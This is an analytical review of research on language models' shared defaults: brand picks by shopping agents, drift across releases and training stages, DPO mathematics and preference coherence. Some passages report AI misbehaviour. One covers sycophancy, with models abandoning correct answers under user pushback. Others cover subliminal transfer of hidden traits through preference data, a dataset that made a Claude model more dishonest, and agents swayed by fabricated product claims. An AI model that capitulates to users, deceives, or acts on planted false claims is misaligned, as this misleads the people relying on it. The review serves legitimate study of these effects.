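| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 11% | 11.8% | 13.7% | 20.5% | 21.4% |
| Caching | 0% | 27% | 33% | 46% | 57% |
| Observability | 12% | 24% | 32% | 35% | 42% |
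| Forms and validation | 18% | 15% | 27% | 59% | 48% |
| Authentication | 52% | 50% | 42% | 50% | 64% |
| Email | 32% | 15% | 17% | 32% | 34% |
| Feature flags | 66% | 64% | 78% | 75% | 71% |

The overall figures look more like a single jump than the steady rise Amplifying reports. The increase of 6.8 points between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 is well outside sampling error, but none of the other changes between releases is. The rise is also less consistent within individual categories than Amplifying reports. Of the six, only caching (storing results so that a program can reuse them) and observability (tracking what a running program does) rise at every release. Email falls by half and then recovers.

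If the responses were spread evenly over 20 categories, each category's percentages are based on about 40 answers, with a margin of error of up to 15 points. The rise in caching from 0% to 57% is far too large to be noise, but most of the changes in feature flags could be. Classification adds some uncertainty too. In the February study, the researchers could extract a pick from only 85.3% of responses and left out the rest, so a pick's share could change just because a new version words its answers more clearly.

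The share of custom code also depends on the tasks. In a separate set of 240 decisions about authentication, the part of a program that handles logins, 82.5% of the solutions were custom code, much more than for any release in the table. Shares from different sets of tasks therefore can't be compared to measure change over time.

That figure comes from *AI agents are reshaping market share. Who's winning?*, a page where Amplifying sells reports to investors and tells them that "every model release shifts defaults." The company's income depends on this being true, but its own numbers support a weaker claim, that some releases shift some defaults a great deal. Still, for a company that sells caching software, it is a serious change when its customer base goes, over five releases, from never building its own cache to doing so more than half the time.

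### Is a fixed version steadier than a product name?

A fixed version is steadier, mainly because the company can replace the model behind a product name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that OpenAI can reassign to updated versions. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

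According to the same review, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou repeated a prompt to the same version of a model, the answer changed 2.8% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 7.0% for GPT-4. They found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions.

A model's behaviour can change even when its version stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found a change much larger than the minor differences Anthropic warns of. In June, a Claude 4.6 model set to low effort used extended thinking on 59% of runs. Later, with the same ID and setting, it used it on none. One component of the bias the paper measured fell by half while a related component stayed exactly the same, so an overall score might not have shown the change.

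According to the paper, the model's weights stayed the same but the rule for when it thinks changed. The paper recommends recording the date of every test and repeating some fixed questions to check for changes. A shopping test could reuse the same few pages of staplers.

Another report describes a more dramatic change but deserves less confidence. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o to judge the work of an agent that adapts to its judgments. The link between the judge and the agent's preferences averaged 1.176 on the paper's scale in May 2026, but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The authors checked that the procedure and model ID were the same, and they call a silent update "the only plausible explanation."

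The eight results of exactly zero could come from an update to the model or from a fault in the test, such as software that no longer reads the judge's replies correctly. A real change in the model's taste would normally leave some variation between runs, though. The chance of getting such a gap by sampling alone is tiny, which rules out bad luck but not a broken test.

A larger limitation is that fixed versions don't stay available. Google withdrew Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview when its successor arrived, and three of the 44 models in Parikh's July census were no longer available by the autumn. Once a closed model is withdrawn, nobody outside the company can repeat a test on it. A business that requests a specific version therefore postpones the change and gains some control over when it happens.

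It can use that time to show both versions the same products before it switches. Changes as large as the Fitbit's are easy to detect. If an update moves a product's share from 50% to 25%, about 60 runs of each version give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

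## Where do shared defaults come from in training?

Tests on open models suggest that many shared defaults begin in pretraining and that later training strengthens some and replaces others. Which stage matters most depends on the question. When a model only has to name something, training on example answers does the most to make it give the usual answer. When it has to recommend a brand, the largest change usually comes in the next stage, when it is trained to favor the better of two answers.

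### Four stages of training

Post-training usually has several stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, follows a common order:

1. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer questions.
2. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train it further on example requests with good answers, so that it learns to respond like an assistant.
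3. In *preference optimization*, it learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better than the other.
4. In *reinforcement learning*, it writes its own answers, a program scores them (for example by checking the result of a sum), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

A common method for the third stage is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. For a request *x* with a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, training tries to reduce the loss

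L = −log σ( β [ r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ] ), where r(y) = log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

averaged over all pairs. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to answer *y*, and π₀(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage. The function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training holds the model close to the frozen copy.

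The two copies start out identical, so both values of r are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.626.

DPO therefore rewards a model only for raising the probability of the better answer relative to that of the worse one. If the better answers in a dataset tend to be longer, more cautious or more like the writing of a particular model, training rewards those traits too, even if no one intended it.

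### A saved copy after each stage

Most companies release only the finished model, so outsiders can't see when in training a default appeared. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes its models' weights after each stage of training. A researcher can ask each copy the same question and see at which stage the answer changes.

Parikh did this in the one-word census and the brand study, using OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Tulu 3 8B. The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of weights. The institute pretrained the OLMo models itself, while Tulu starts from Meta's base model Llama 3.1 8B. This test alone can't separate the effect of a stage's method from the effect of its data, because a change between two copies reflects both.

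### Naming the usual answer

For the census, Parikh had every copy answer each of the 96 requests 20 times. The table shows how often each copy's answer matched the most common answer among the 105 finished models.

| Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

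Fine-tuning is the largest step in all three. But part of that step is just the model learning to answer at all, since a base model may respond to "Name a tree" with something that isn't a tree.

To get around this, Parikh compared the probabilities that each copy gave to about six leading answers per category. The base models already ranked the usual answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after fine-tuning, but the usual answer's share of the probability rose from 44% to 58%. Fine-tuning mostly made this model more likely to give the answers it already ranked first.

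The word "serendipity" looks like an exception. When asked to pick a word, the OLMo 3.1 32B base model never gave it in 199 valid answers, but after fine-tuning it was the top answer, at 14%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In some of these, the model uses a made-up tool that returns random words, most often "serendipity".

The base model never produced the word in 199 responses, so its true rate was probably below about 1.5%, and fine-tuning raised it at least ninefold. But DPO then cut the rate to 7%, and reinforcement learning cut it to 2%. The two smaller models never produced the word at any stage. These examples therefore can't explain why so many commercial models choose it.

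### Recommending a brand

The brand study's main comparison of training stages covers the 26 categories in which models tend to name one brand but pick another. For running shoes, they name Nike but pick Brooks. Parikh gave each copy a list of both brands and a third, asked which it would pick, and measured the probability of each. Base models favour whichever brand is listed first, so Parikh averaged the results over two orders.

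The table shows the probability of the usually picked brand when compared only with the usually named one.

| Model | Base | After fine-tuning | Change at DPO, in points | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 | 16 to 33 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 | 6 to 16 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 | 7 to 25 |

Fine-tuning had little consistent effect, DPO moved all three models towards the usually picked brand, and reinforcement learning left them about there.

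The models can't have learned these defaults from brand comparisons in the preference data, because there are almost none. Parikh searched 260,000 OLMo preference pairs for requests for advice in the 26 categories. The brand that models usually pick came first in the preferred answer three times and in the rejected answer once. The brand they usually name came first five times in preferred answers and five times in rejected ones. The search could miss indirect associations, such as a brand that often appears in well-written answers about something else.

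Training also changes preferences that don't involve brands. When OLMo 3 7B had to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto rose from 5% in the base model to 27% after fine-tuning and 67% after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%.

The timing is less clear than the table suggests. Parikh also sampled actual picks from lists the fine-tuned models had written. The brand each model usually picked gained 11 points at DPO in Tulu and 15 in OLMo 3.1 32B. In OLMo 3 7B, it gained only 2 points at DPO and another 6 at reinforcement learning. When OLMo 3.1 32B recommended a brand without a list, much of the shift had already happened at fine-tuning. DPO has the most consistent effect of the three later stages, but it isn't the only stage that matters.

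Pretraining had already linked some of these brands to recommendations. Tulu's base model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, but completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10.

### How much is there before fine-tuning?

If base models already have these favourites, fine-tuning might only bring them out. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* with metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on just under 1,000 examples, 30 of which taught the format of a metaphor but used none of the five topics. The model still developed a clear favourite for every topic except hope.

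They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. The added metaphor's share rose to between 48% and 92% when it was already the model's favourite, but reached only 1% to 12% when it was the sixth favourite. Metaphors about food had no effect. After training on an example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a shared answer but not introduce one. Their follow-up suggests a weaker conclusion, because the model did learn an implausible metaphor for time once it was repeated five to seven times in the data, which is still less than 1% of the training examples. An unfamiliar answer needs more repetition than a familiar one, but a commercial dataset with millions of examples could easily contain enough repetitions.

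Base models can also share defaults without any fine-tuning. The researchers started the text with "Sure! Happy to help." to make three base models continue as an assistant would. Llama, OLMo 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 all compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge more often than to anything else. They differed on time, which Llama compared to a river in 87% of answers, while OLMo and Qwen mostly compared it to a thief.

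The agreement may come partly from chatbot text as well as human writing, since pretraining data can include both. Fortier and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why Qwen3 needed less prompting to settle on a few answers. Some shared defaults could have passed from one company's assistant to another's base model through the web.

### Do the later stages create anything new?

Two studies of random choices seem to disagree about where shared defaults come from in training. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) asked OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 for random choices, such as a digit, using 100 different lead-ins. The base models' favourites depended heavily on the wording. After fine-tuning, the wording hardly mattered, and the answers closely followed a pattern that the base model had already shown for one of the lead-ins. DPO and reinforcement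 learning then mostly made the most common answers in that pattern more common.

The researchers chose the matching pattern after seeing the fine-tuned answers, taking the closest of 100, so some resemblance was likely by chance. They also found that a pattern from one model's base version could predict which default the other model would settle on, which could explain how separate companies end up with the same default.

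By contrast, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) found that finished models avoided multiples of 10, a habit that base models seemed to lack. The study calculated the exact probability of every whole number in a range for 15 pairs of base and finished models. Base models chose multiples of 10 at 0.92 to 1.12 times the rate expected by chance, while finished models chose them at no more than 0.12 times that rate.

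The two results may be compatible because Ansari gave the base models only one kind of prompt. A base model might treat round numbers normally after that kind of prompt but avoid them after another, and later training could then make the avoidance general. Neither study tested this.

Ansari also shows that a model can become more predictable without becoming more like other models. All 15 models spread their choices less evenly after post-training. But for ranges larger than 1 to 10, no number was the favourite in more than 42% of the tests on post-trained models. Post-training raised the probability of 17 in ten models and lowered it in five.

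### The training data matter too

The same sequence of methods can reduce variety at different points. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows two versions of OLMo 3 7B from the same base model. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, while Instruct answers directly. The researchers measured variety as how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. Changes are in percentage points of the base model's variety.

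| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think's fine-tuning examples came from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's came from a wider range of sources, and Instruct kept more variety until DPO removed much of it. DPO removed little variety from Think, probably because Think had little left by then.

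Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned copy of Think and also covered different tasks, so Karouzos and colleagues can't isolate the effect of the number of sources. They can show only that the loss varies with the data. Versions trained with reinforcement learning alone kept 93% of the variety on average, but they solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

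### Can all of these findings be true?

The findings can all be true because the studies measure different things. The census measures how often a model gives the usual answer, the brand study measures which of two brands the model chooses more often, and Karouzos and colleagues measure how much the answers vary, regardless of which answers they are. A model can give its favourite answer more often without changing its favourite, or switch to a new favourite while its answers stay just as varied.

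Parikh also tested the same models on 23 census categories, asking them to "choose" as well as to "name". In the base models, the verb made little difference. DPO then moved the answers to "choose" towards those that finished models usually give. So the stage at which a default changes seems to depend partly on the task, even when the topic stays the same. OLMo 3.1 32B fits this pattern less well, because its shift had already begun at fine-tuning, before DPO.

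The mathematics of DPO shows how a late stage can change the winner while relying on earlier learning. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), if an answer *y* has a reward R(y), the ideal result of training is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(R(y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's old probability gets multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward.

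Suppose a fine-tuned model recommends Nike 70% of the time, Brooks 25% and other brands 5%. If the reward multiplies Brooks's probability by 4, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 100%, Brooks rises to 57% and Nike falls to 40%. The same factor would raise a brand that starts at 0.1% to only about 0.4%. A modest reward can therefore change which brand comes first, but mainly among brands the model was already fairly likely to recommend.

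The usually picked brand was the base model's second choice in only 2 or 3 of the 26 categories when the model just had to name a brand, so training doesn't simply promote the runner-up. A brand's link to advice seems to matter more than its rank in naming.

The formula also can't explain why Brooks would earn a higher reward in data that hardly mention it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that when a model already leaned towards one group's political opinions, DPO on an equal mix of both sides' opinions left it close to where it started. If DPO treats brands similarly, a handful of nearly balanced mentions should have changed little. Some other difference between the better and worse answers probably affects brand choices too.

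### Can one company's model shape another's?

Parikh suspects that the preferences come from the models that judge which answers are better. Developers often use another company's model for this. In *Tulu 3* (2024), several models answer each request, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rates every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well it follows instructions. For half of OLMo 3's answer pairs, the developers treat Qwen3 32B's answer as better than the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B's, without having either answer judged.

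Other developers can then reuse the same material. The model in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) learned from a set of OLMo's ready-made pairs, written by the same two Qwen models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) took its requests from another OLMo set and used a Qwen model as a judge. In this way, a few models could influence the defaults of many others.

To test the idea, Parikh looked at categories in which GPT-4o recommends a different brand from the favourite of Tulu's base model. DPO moved Tulu's picks towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 points, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. This is what we would expect if a judge passes on its taste, but it is weak evidence for several reasons:

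- Parikh tested a newer release of GPT-4o than the one that rated Tulu's data, and its favourite brands may have changed.
- The effect is uncertain. A 95% interval would run from roughly 1 to 15 points.
- GPT-4o's favourites probably overlap with those of other models. A general move towards commonly recommended brands would look much the same as a move towards the judge's own.

A similar test on OLMo found no clear effect. DPO with Qwen3 32B as the teacher shifted the two OLMo models' picks by −4 and +3 points, and both intervals include zero.

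There is better evidence that preference data can pass on a trait that its examples don't show. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. In OLMo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during direct preference optimization (DPO). Yet a search of the preference data found only 11 examples in which a user corrected a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in.

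The cause seems to be the contrast between the two Qwen models, because the larger one gives in far more often. After DPO on only the pairs written by these two models, the trained model gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the smaller model's answers counted as better, that rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

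This result gives only limited support to the explanation for brands. Blank and colleagues found that judged answers had a weaker effect on giving in to users than the Qwen pairs did, and Tulu's original DPO stage slightly reduced it. For brands, the move towards the teacher appeared in Tulu, which had a judge, but not in OLMo. Different traits may spread in different ways, or the small effect in Tulu may be due to chance.

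Preferences can also pass between model families when one model is trained on another's answers. Liu and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to lean towards opposite sides on survey questions. They then trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on these teacher models' answers to mathematics, general knowledge and common-sense questions. None of these questions asked for an opinion, yet the smaller models' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers' in every combination. The researchers had deliberately given the teachers clear leanings, so an ordinary teacher could have a smaller effect.

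Preference pairs can also carry traits across model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects ordinary pairs whose preferred answers fit a hidden trait slightly more than the rejected ones. Different student models trained on these pairs then show the trait, even though the pairs are about unrelated subjects. Developers wouldn't normally select data this way, but a judge with consistent preferences might do something similar by accident.

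*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that models used as judges favour student models trained on data from models related to the judge, and that this bias is especially hard to detect on subjective questions. If developers use such a judge to choose training answers, the next model could become even more similar to it. The study did not test what the student models would later recommend to a shopper.

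### What this can't show about commercial models

None of these tests shows how the leading commercial models got their defaults. Developers don't publish a copy of the model after each training stage, and outsiders don't know which answers the models learned from or who rated those answers. If GPT and Claude both recommend Brooks running shoes, the reason could be the same shoe reviews on the web, human raters with similar tastes, or training on answers from related models.

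The three models with a saved copy from every training stage also come from one institute and share much of their training recipe. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning moved in the same direction in both of Parikh's studies, but it has only a base and a final copy, so the stage responsible is unknown. Parikh describes applying the findings to leading commercial models as an analogy. The two DeepSeek versions with a shared base show that later training can change a model's defaults considerably, but not whether fine-tuning, preference data or reinforcement learning caused the change.

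Even full access to the training data might not be enough to predict a model's defaults. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built thousands of ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. In a test with 64 datasets, machine learning researchers correctly predicted a side effect 63% of the time and a leading AI model was right 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The datasets came from a search for surprising effects, so the effects of everyday training data may be easier to predict.

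Ye and colleagues also cite a rare disclosure about a closed model. Anthropic reported that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. The effect was discovered only after the model's release.

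## Are defaults a stable disposition or noise?

Defaults are partly a stable disposition and partly noise, and how much of each depends on what we measure. An agent's choice of stapler in a single run can be due to chance. How often it buys each stapler over many runs is more stable, though this changes with the wording and the page. Its responses to prices, ratings and what the user says they need are the most stable.

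### The case for each view

Agents' choices show patterns that pure noise would not produce, which supports the view that their defaults are a stable disposition. An agent that chose at random would buy each of eight products in about 12.5% of runs, but Claude Sonnet 4 bought one fitness watch in 45% of runs, even though its position on the page kept changing. When the team behind the mock shop ACES repeated its trials seven weeks later, Claude and GPT-4.1 weighed price, ratings and position almost exactly as before. A higher price made every model the team tested less likely to buy a product. The models also differed from one another by more than chance would explain.

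One argument that defaults are noise is that they often change with details that shouldn't matter. Lightly rewording a prompt changed a model's list of brands about as much as switching to another company's model did. When GPT-4.1 chose among eight identical products, it bought the one in the top left corner of the page 37% of the time and the one in the bottom right 4% of the time. A shopper who preferred one product would choose it wherever it appeared. On this view, the model has no preference but has to choose something, so small details of the prompt and page determine its choice. Getting the same choice in repeated runs doesn't refute this, because the same prompt and kind of page would push the model the same way each time.

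A fair test of whether an agent has a real disposition includes changes that are irrelevant to the buyer and changes that are relevant. The agent's choice should stay the same when a word is replaced with a synonym or the page is shuffled, but it should change when a better product appears or the buyer states a need. An agent that chose at random would ignore a better product, and so would one that always bought the most famous brand.

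### How to divide the variation

Suppose a researcher runs an agent 10 times with "buy a good stapler" and 10 times with "get me a decent stapler". The agent picks stapler A in 8 of the 10 runs with the first wording and in 2 of the 10 with the other. It picks stapler B in the rest. One minus the sum of the squared shares gives the probability that two randomly drawn runs disagree. Over all 20 runs, each stapler has a 50% share, so the total variation is

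1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.50

Within either wording, the shares are 80% and 20%, which gives

1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32

The other 0.18, or 36% of the variation, comes from differences in wording. The remaining 64% would persist if every user typed the same words.

The table compares this agent with three others. "Within" is the average variation inside each wording.

| A's share with each wording | Total | Within | Between |
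|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% and 70% | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The agents with a total of 0.50 each pick A in half their runs, so none of them favours either stapler on average. But a tester who used only one wording would report a strong preference in the 80–20 case and a perfectly consistent one in the 100–0 case. The agent in the bottom row does favour A, whichever way the user asks, even though nearly all of its variation is random. How consistently an agent repeats its choice under one wording is therefore not enough to show whether it has a real preference.

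Small samples exaggerate the variance between wordings. If A's true share were 50% under both wordings, 10 runs of each would still show a variance of about 0.025 between them on average, because two samples rarely match exactly. The example's 0.18 is well above that, and a gap as wide as 8 to 2 would arise by chance only 1% or 2% of the time. The result also depends on which wordings the researcher compares, since two near-synonyms may produce a smaller gap than very different requests.

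### Are model preferences coherent?

Researchers also disagree about the broader question of whether language models have coherent preferences about anything. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that they do. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, to which the models had to answer A or B. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one event to the other.

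They then fitted a *utility* to each outcome, a number for how highly the model ranks it, which varies at random around an average. If outcome x has average μₓ and standard deviation σₓ, the model prefers it to outcome y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and larger numbers into higher probabilities. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.5 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model prefers x 76% of the time. A model with a fixed ranking can therefore still give the opposite answer in about a quarter of runs.

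If a model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, no set of average utilities could rank the three in a way that matched its answers. Coin tosses would produce such a cycle 25% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles less than 1% of the time in the largest models.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated this kind of test on seven newer models, with choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. A ranking fitted to some of a model's choices predicted the rest with 94% accuracy on average, and never less than 89%. But the paper is mainly about a gap between these rankings and what the models do.

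Coherent choices also don't have to reflect quality. An agent that ranked staplers alphabetically would never produce a cycle. Asking each question in both orders hides position effects, because a model that always answered A would choose each option in a pair 50% of the time and look indifferent.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that results like these depend heavily on the method. They gave five models 180 survey questions with four possible answers each. Then they reversed the order of the answers or asked for an answer's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in human surveys. The models ran at temperature 0 and the researchers averaged three runs, so random sampling is an unlikely cause.

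However, that benchmark is easier to exceed than it sounds. Averaging the answers of many people who disagree brings countries' averages closer together. One step on a four-point scale is 0.333, so a model would reach the benchmark if it moved about one answer in three by a single step.

The more serious challenge is Khan and colleagues' case study of *Utility Engineering*. When they let a model say it was indifferent between two outcomes, the paper's high-level findings did not replicate. This suggests that forcing a choice creates part of the apparent ranking.

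For shopping, though, a forced choice is realistic, because a user who asks for a stapler wants the agent to pick one even if all eight options are equally good. A preference so weak that the model would report a tie if allowed can still determine which seller gets the order.

Mazeika and colleagues had already tested some changes of format. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), the preferences they fitted stayed coherent after translation into seven languages, rephrasing, new option labels and the addition of unrelated text, which are similar to the superficial changes that altered the survey answers. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* also argues that the setting in which a developer deploys a model reshapes its preferences, so preferences that stay coherent across formats may still change when the model is given a different job.

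The type of question also matters. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), scores on a standard values questionnaire varied by 9.3% of their average across five versions of each prompt, compared with 2.5% for decisions in concrete scenarios. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models chose between actions with uncertain outcomes. Preferences inferred from those choices described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

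What a model says it values in a stapler is probably a poor guide to which one it will buy. But choices can be unstable too. Khan and colleagues found that format mattered when models compared cover letters in a simulated hiring task.

The study closest to shopping supports the sceptics. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) collected judgments about flights, apartments and hotels from six models and tested whether one stable set of dollar values could reproduce each model's average answers. Inconsistencies remained, particularly between answers to different types of question. For example, a model might value a hotel's better location at $40 when asked one way and $15 when asked another.

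Random variation can't easily explain this, because the test concerns averages. The result also doesn't have to contradict the low rate of cycles, since a model can rank options consistently within one type of question and still rank or value them differently in another. A test of a shopping agent therefore has to resemble the purchase it is meant to predict.

### What remains without random sampling

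Another way to look for a preference is to remove the random draws. Parikh reran the whole one-word census with the temperature set to 0, which should make each model give its most likely answer. The setting took effect on 58 of the 105 services. On the remaining 47, which included all the Claude models as well as GPT-5 and its successors, answers varied about as much as before.

Where the setting worked, some of the least conventional models became much more conventional. The table gives their surprisal scores in bits; higher scores mean more unusual answers.

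| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.30 | 3.32 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 3.68 | 1.83 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3.23 | 2.03 |
| WizardLM-2 | 3.04 | 0.94 |

WizardLM-2 went from one of the most unusual models to the most conventional. It gives rare answers only because it samples widely, and its most likely answers are the same as the other models'. Phi-4 also moved towards the others but still had the highest score, so its unusual answers come partly from sampling and partly from real defaults.

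In the best-known example of a persistent default, Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight runs, but those runs used temperature 1. Claude's service ignores the lower setting, so the rerun could only repeat the original test. The repetition is still informative, because if the model's true rate of saying gouda were below about 69%, eight in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

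To compare the services that ignore the setting, Parikh also scored each model on only its most frequent answer in each category. WizardLM-2's score fell from 3.04 to 1.95, while Fable 5's hardly changed, going from 1.76 to 1.81, so Fable 5's unusual answers are the ones it gives most often. Claude Sonnet 5, from the same generation, scored 1.08.

WizardLM-2's score of 1.95 is twice its score at temperature 0, probably because its choices vary so much that eight runs are too few to show which option it picks most often.

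### Does a default give way to a better product?

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested whether models prefer known brands and how much it takes to change their choice. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. The prompts were in English and Chinese.

When the products had the same price, rating, reviews and ingredients, the models chose the real brand in all 670 trials. Random choice would have picked it about 67 times. The default held for every model, both languages and all four types of product.

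The preference for the real brand was also easy to overturn. In a head-to-head test where the invented brand had clearly better specifications, the real one won only about 3% of the time. Chu and Hou then gave the invented brand one small advantage at a time. The sizes in the table follow from the break-even points they report.

| Advantage of the invented brand | How often it won |
|---|---|
| None | 4–6% |
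| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 64% |
| Price 10% lower | 67% |
| Twice as many reviews | 80% |

These results pass the second part of the test, because agents depart from the default when there is a relevant difference. They also resemble the ACES trials with near-identical listings, in which a tiny advantage usually decided the purchase.

The averages hide a large difference between models. With a rating 0.1 stars higher, the invented brand beat the real one 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. Even with the largest rating advantage, it won only about 43% of the time with Claude. Claude may favor known brands more strongly, or it may be less sensitive to small differences in ratings. The second explanation is plausible because an earlier Claude model overlooked a higher rating more often than its rivals in the mock shop, even when the brands didn't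 differ.

In Chu and Hou's 14,395 trials, specifications explained 82.4% of the variation in how the models ranked products, position 6.5% and brand 1.2%. These percentages depend on the products in the test, so the low figure for brand doesn't show that brand hardly matters. The researchers used specifications that were high, medium or low, which gave the models large differences to respond to.

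| Specifications | Average rank of real brand | Average rank of invented brand |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 1.50 | 5.62 |
| Low | 9.61 | 9.98 |

Brand made a large difference for products of medium quality and almost none for excellent or terrible ones. If every product had been of medium quality, specifications would have explained none of the variation and brand would have explained much more. A page of eight adequate staplers is closer to that case than to a mixture of excellent and terrible ones.

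The pattern also appeared with USB-C cables and AA batteries, where buyers can compare quality more easily. Duracell lost 67% of the time to an invented battery brand with a slightly higher rating, while Anker lost 43% of the time to an invented cable brand. A default can therefore be stronger for one brand than another, even when both win every tie.

A model can also abandon its default for a bad reason. In a second experiment, the products had identical specifications, but the invented brand's description included made-up evidence, such as a clinical trial that never took place. Claude chose the invented brand 55% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 69% and Gemini 99%. Claims that stock was running low worked only about 12% of the time on average.

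More aggressive false claims raised the invented brand's success with GPT-4o-mini to 93% but cut it to 9% with Claude. This suggests that the models respond to reasons but often don't check whether they are true, and that the same reason can have opposite effects on different models.

The real brand regained its advantage when the claims no longer distinguished the products. Agents chose it 20% of the time when one invented brand made such claims, 55% when three did and 94% when all nine did. We would expect this if agents use a known brand mainly as a tie-breaker. A default that seems absent on one page may therefore still determine the choice on another.

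### Does a default give way to a stated need?

Users can also change an agent's choice by saying what they want. For example, the agents in the four-agent test usually chose Canva for general design work but always chose Adobe for professional-level work.

In the screenshot version of ACES, adding one sentence saying that the user was price sensitive multiplied the weight on price by 3.2 for Claude Sonnet 4, 3.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.8 for GPT-4.1. The prompt also told the models to ignore position, but that instruction alone hardly changed the weight on price.

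The top rows of the table show how often each model would buy the $20 stapler with 4.6 stars over the $10 one with 4.4, based on the September 2025 weights. The remaining rows show how often each model would choose from the top half of the page if all eight products were identical, so 50% would mean no position effect.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 stapler, no stated need | 44% | 62% | 45% |
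| $20 stapler, user is price sensitive | 3% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Top row, standard prompt | 78% | 75% | 66% |
| Top row, told to ignore position | 74% | 73% | 60% |
| Top row, also told user is price sensitive | 65% | 65% | 45% |

The added sentence almost removes the disagreement between the models.

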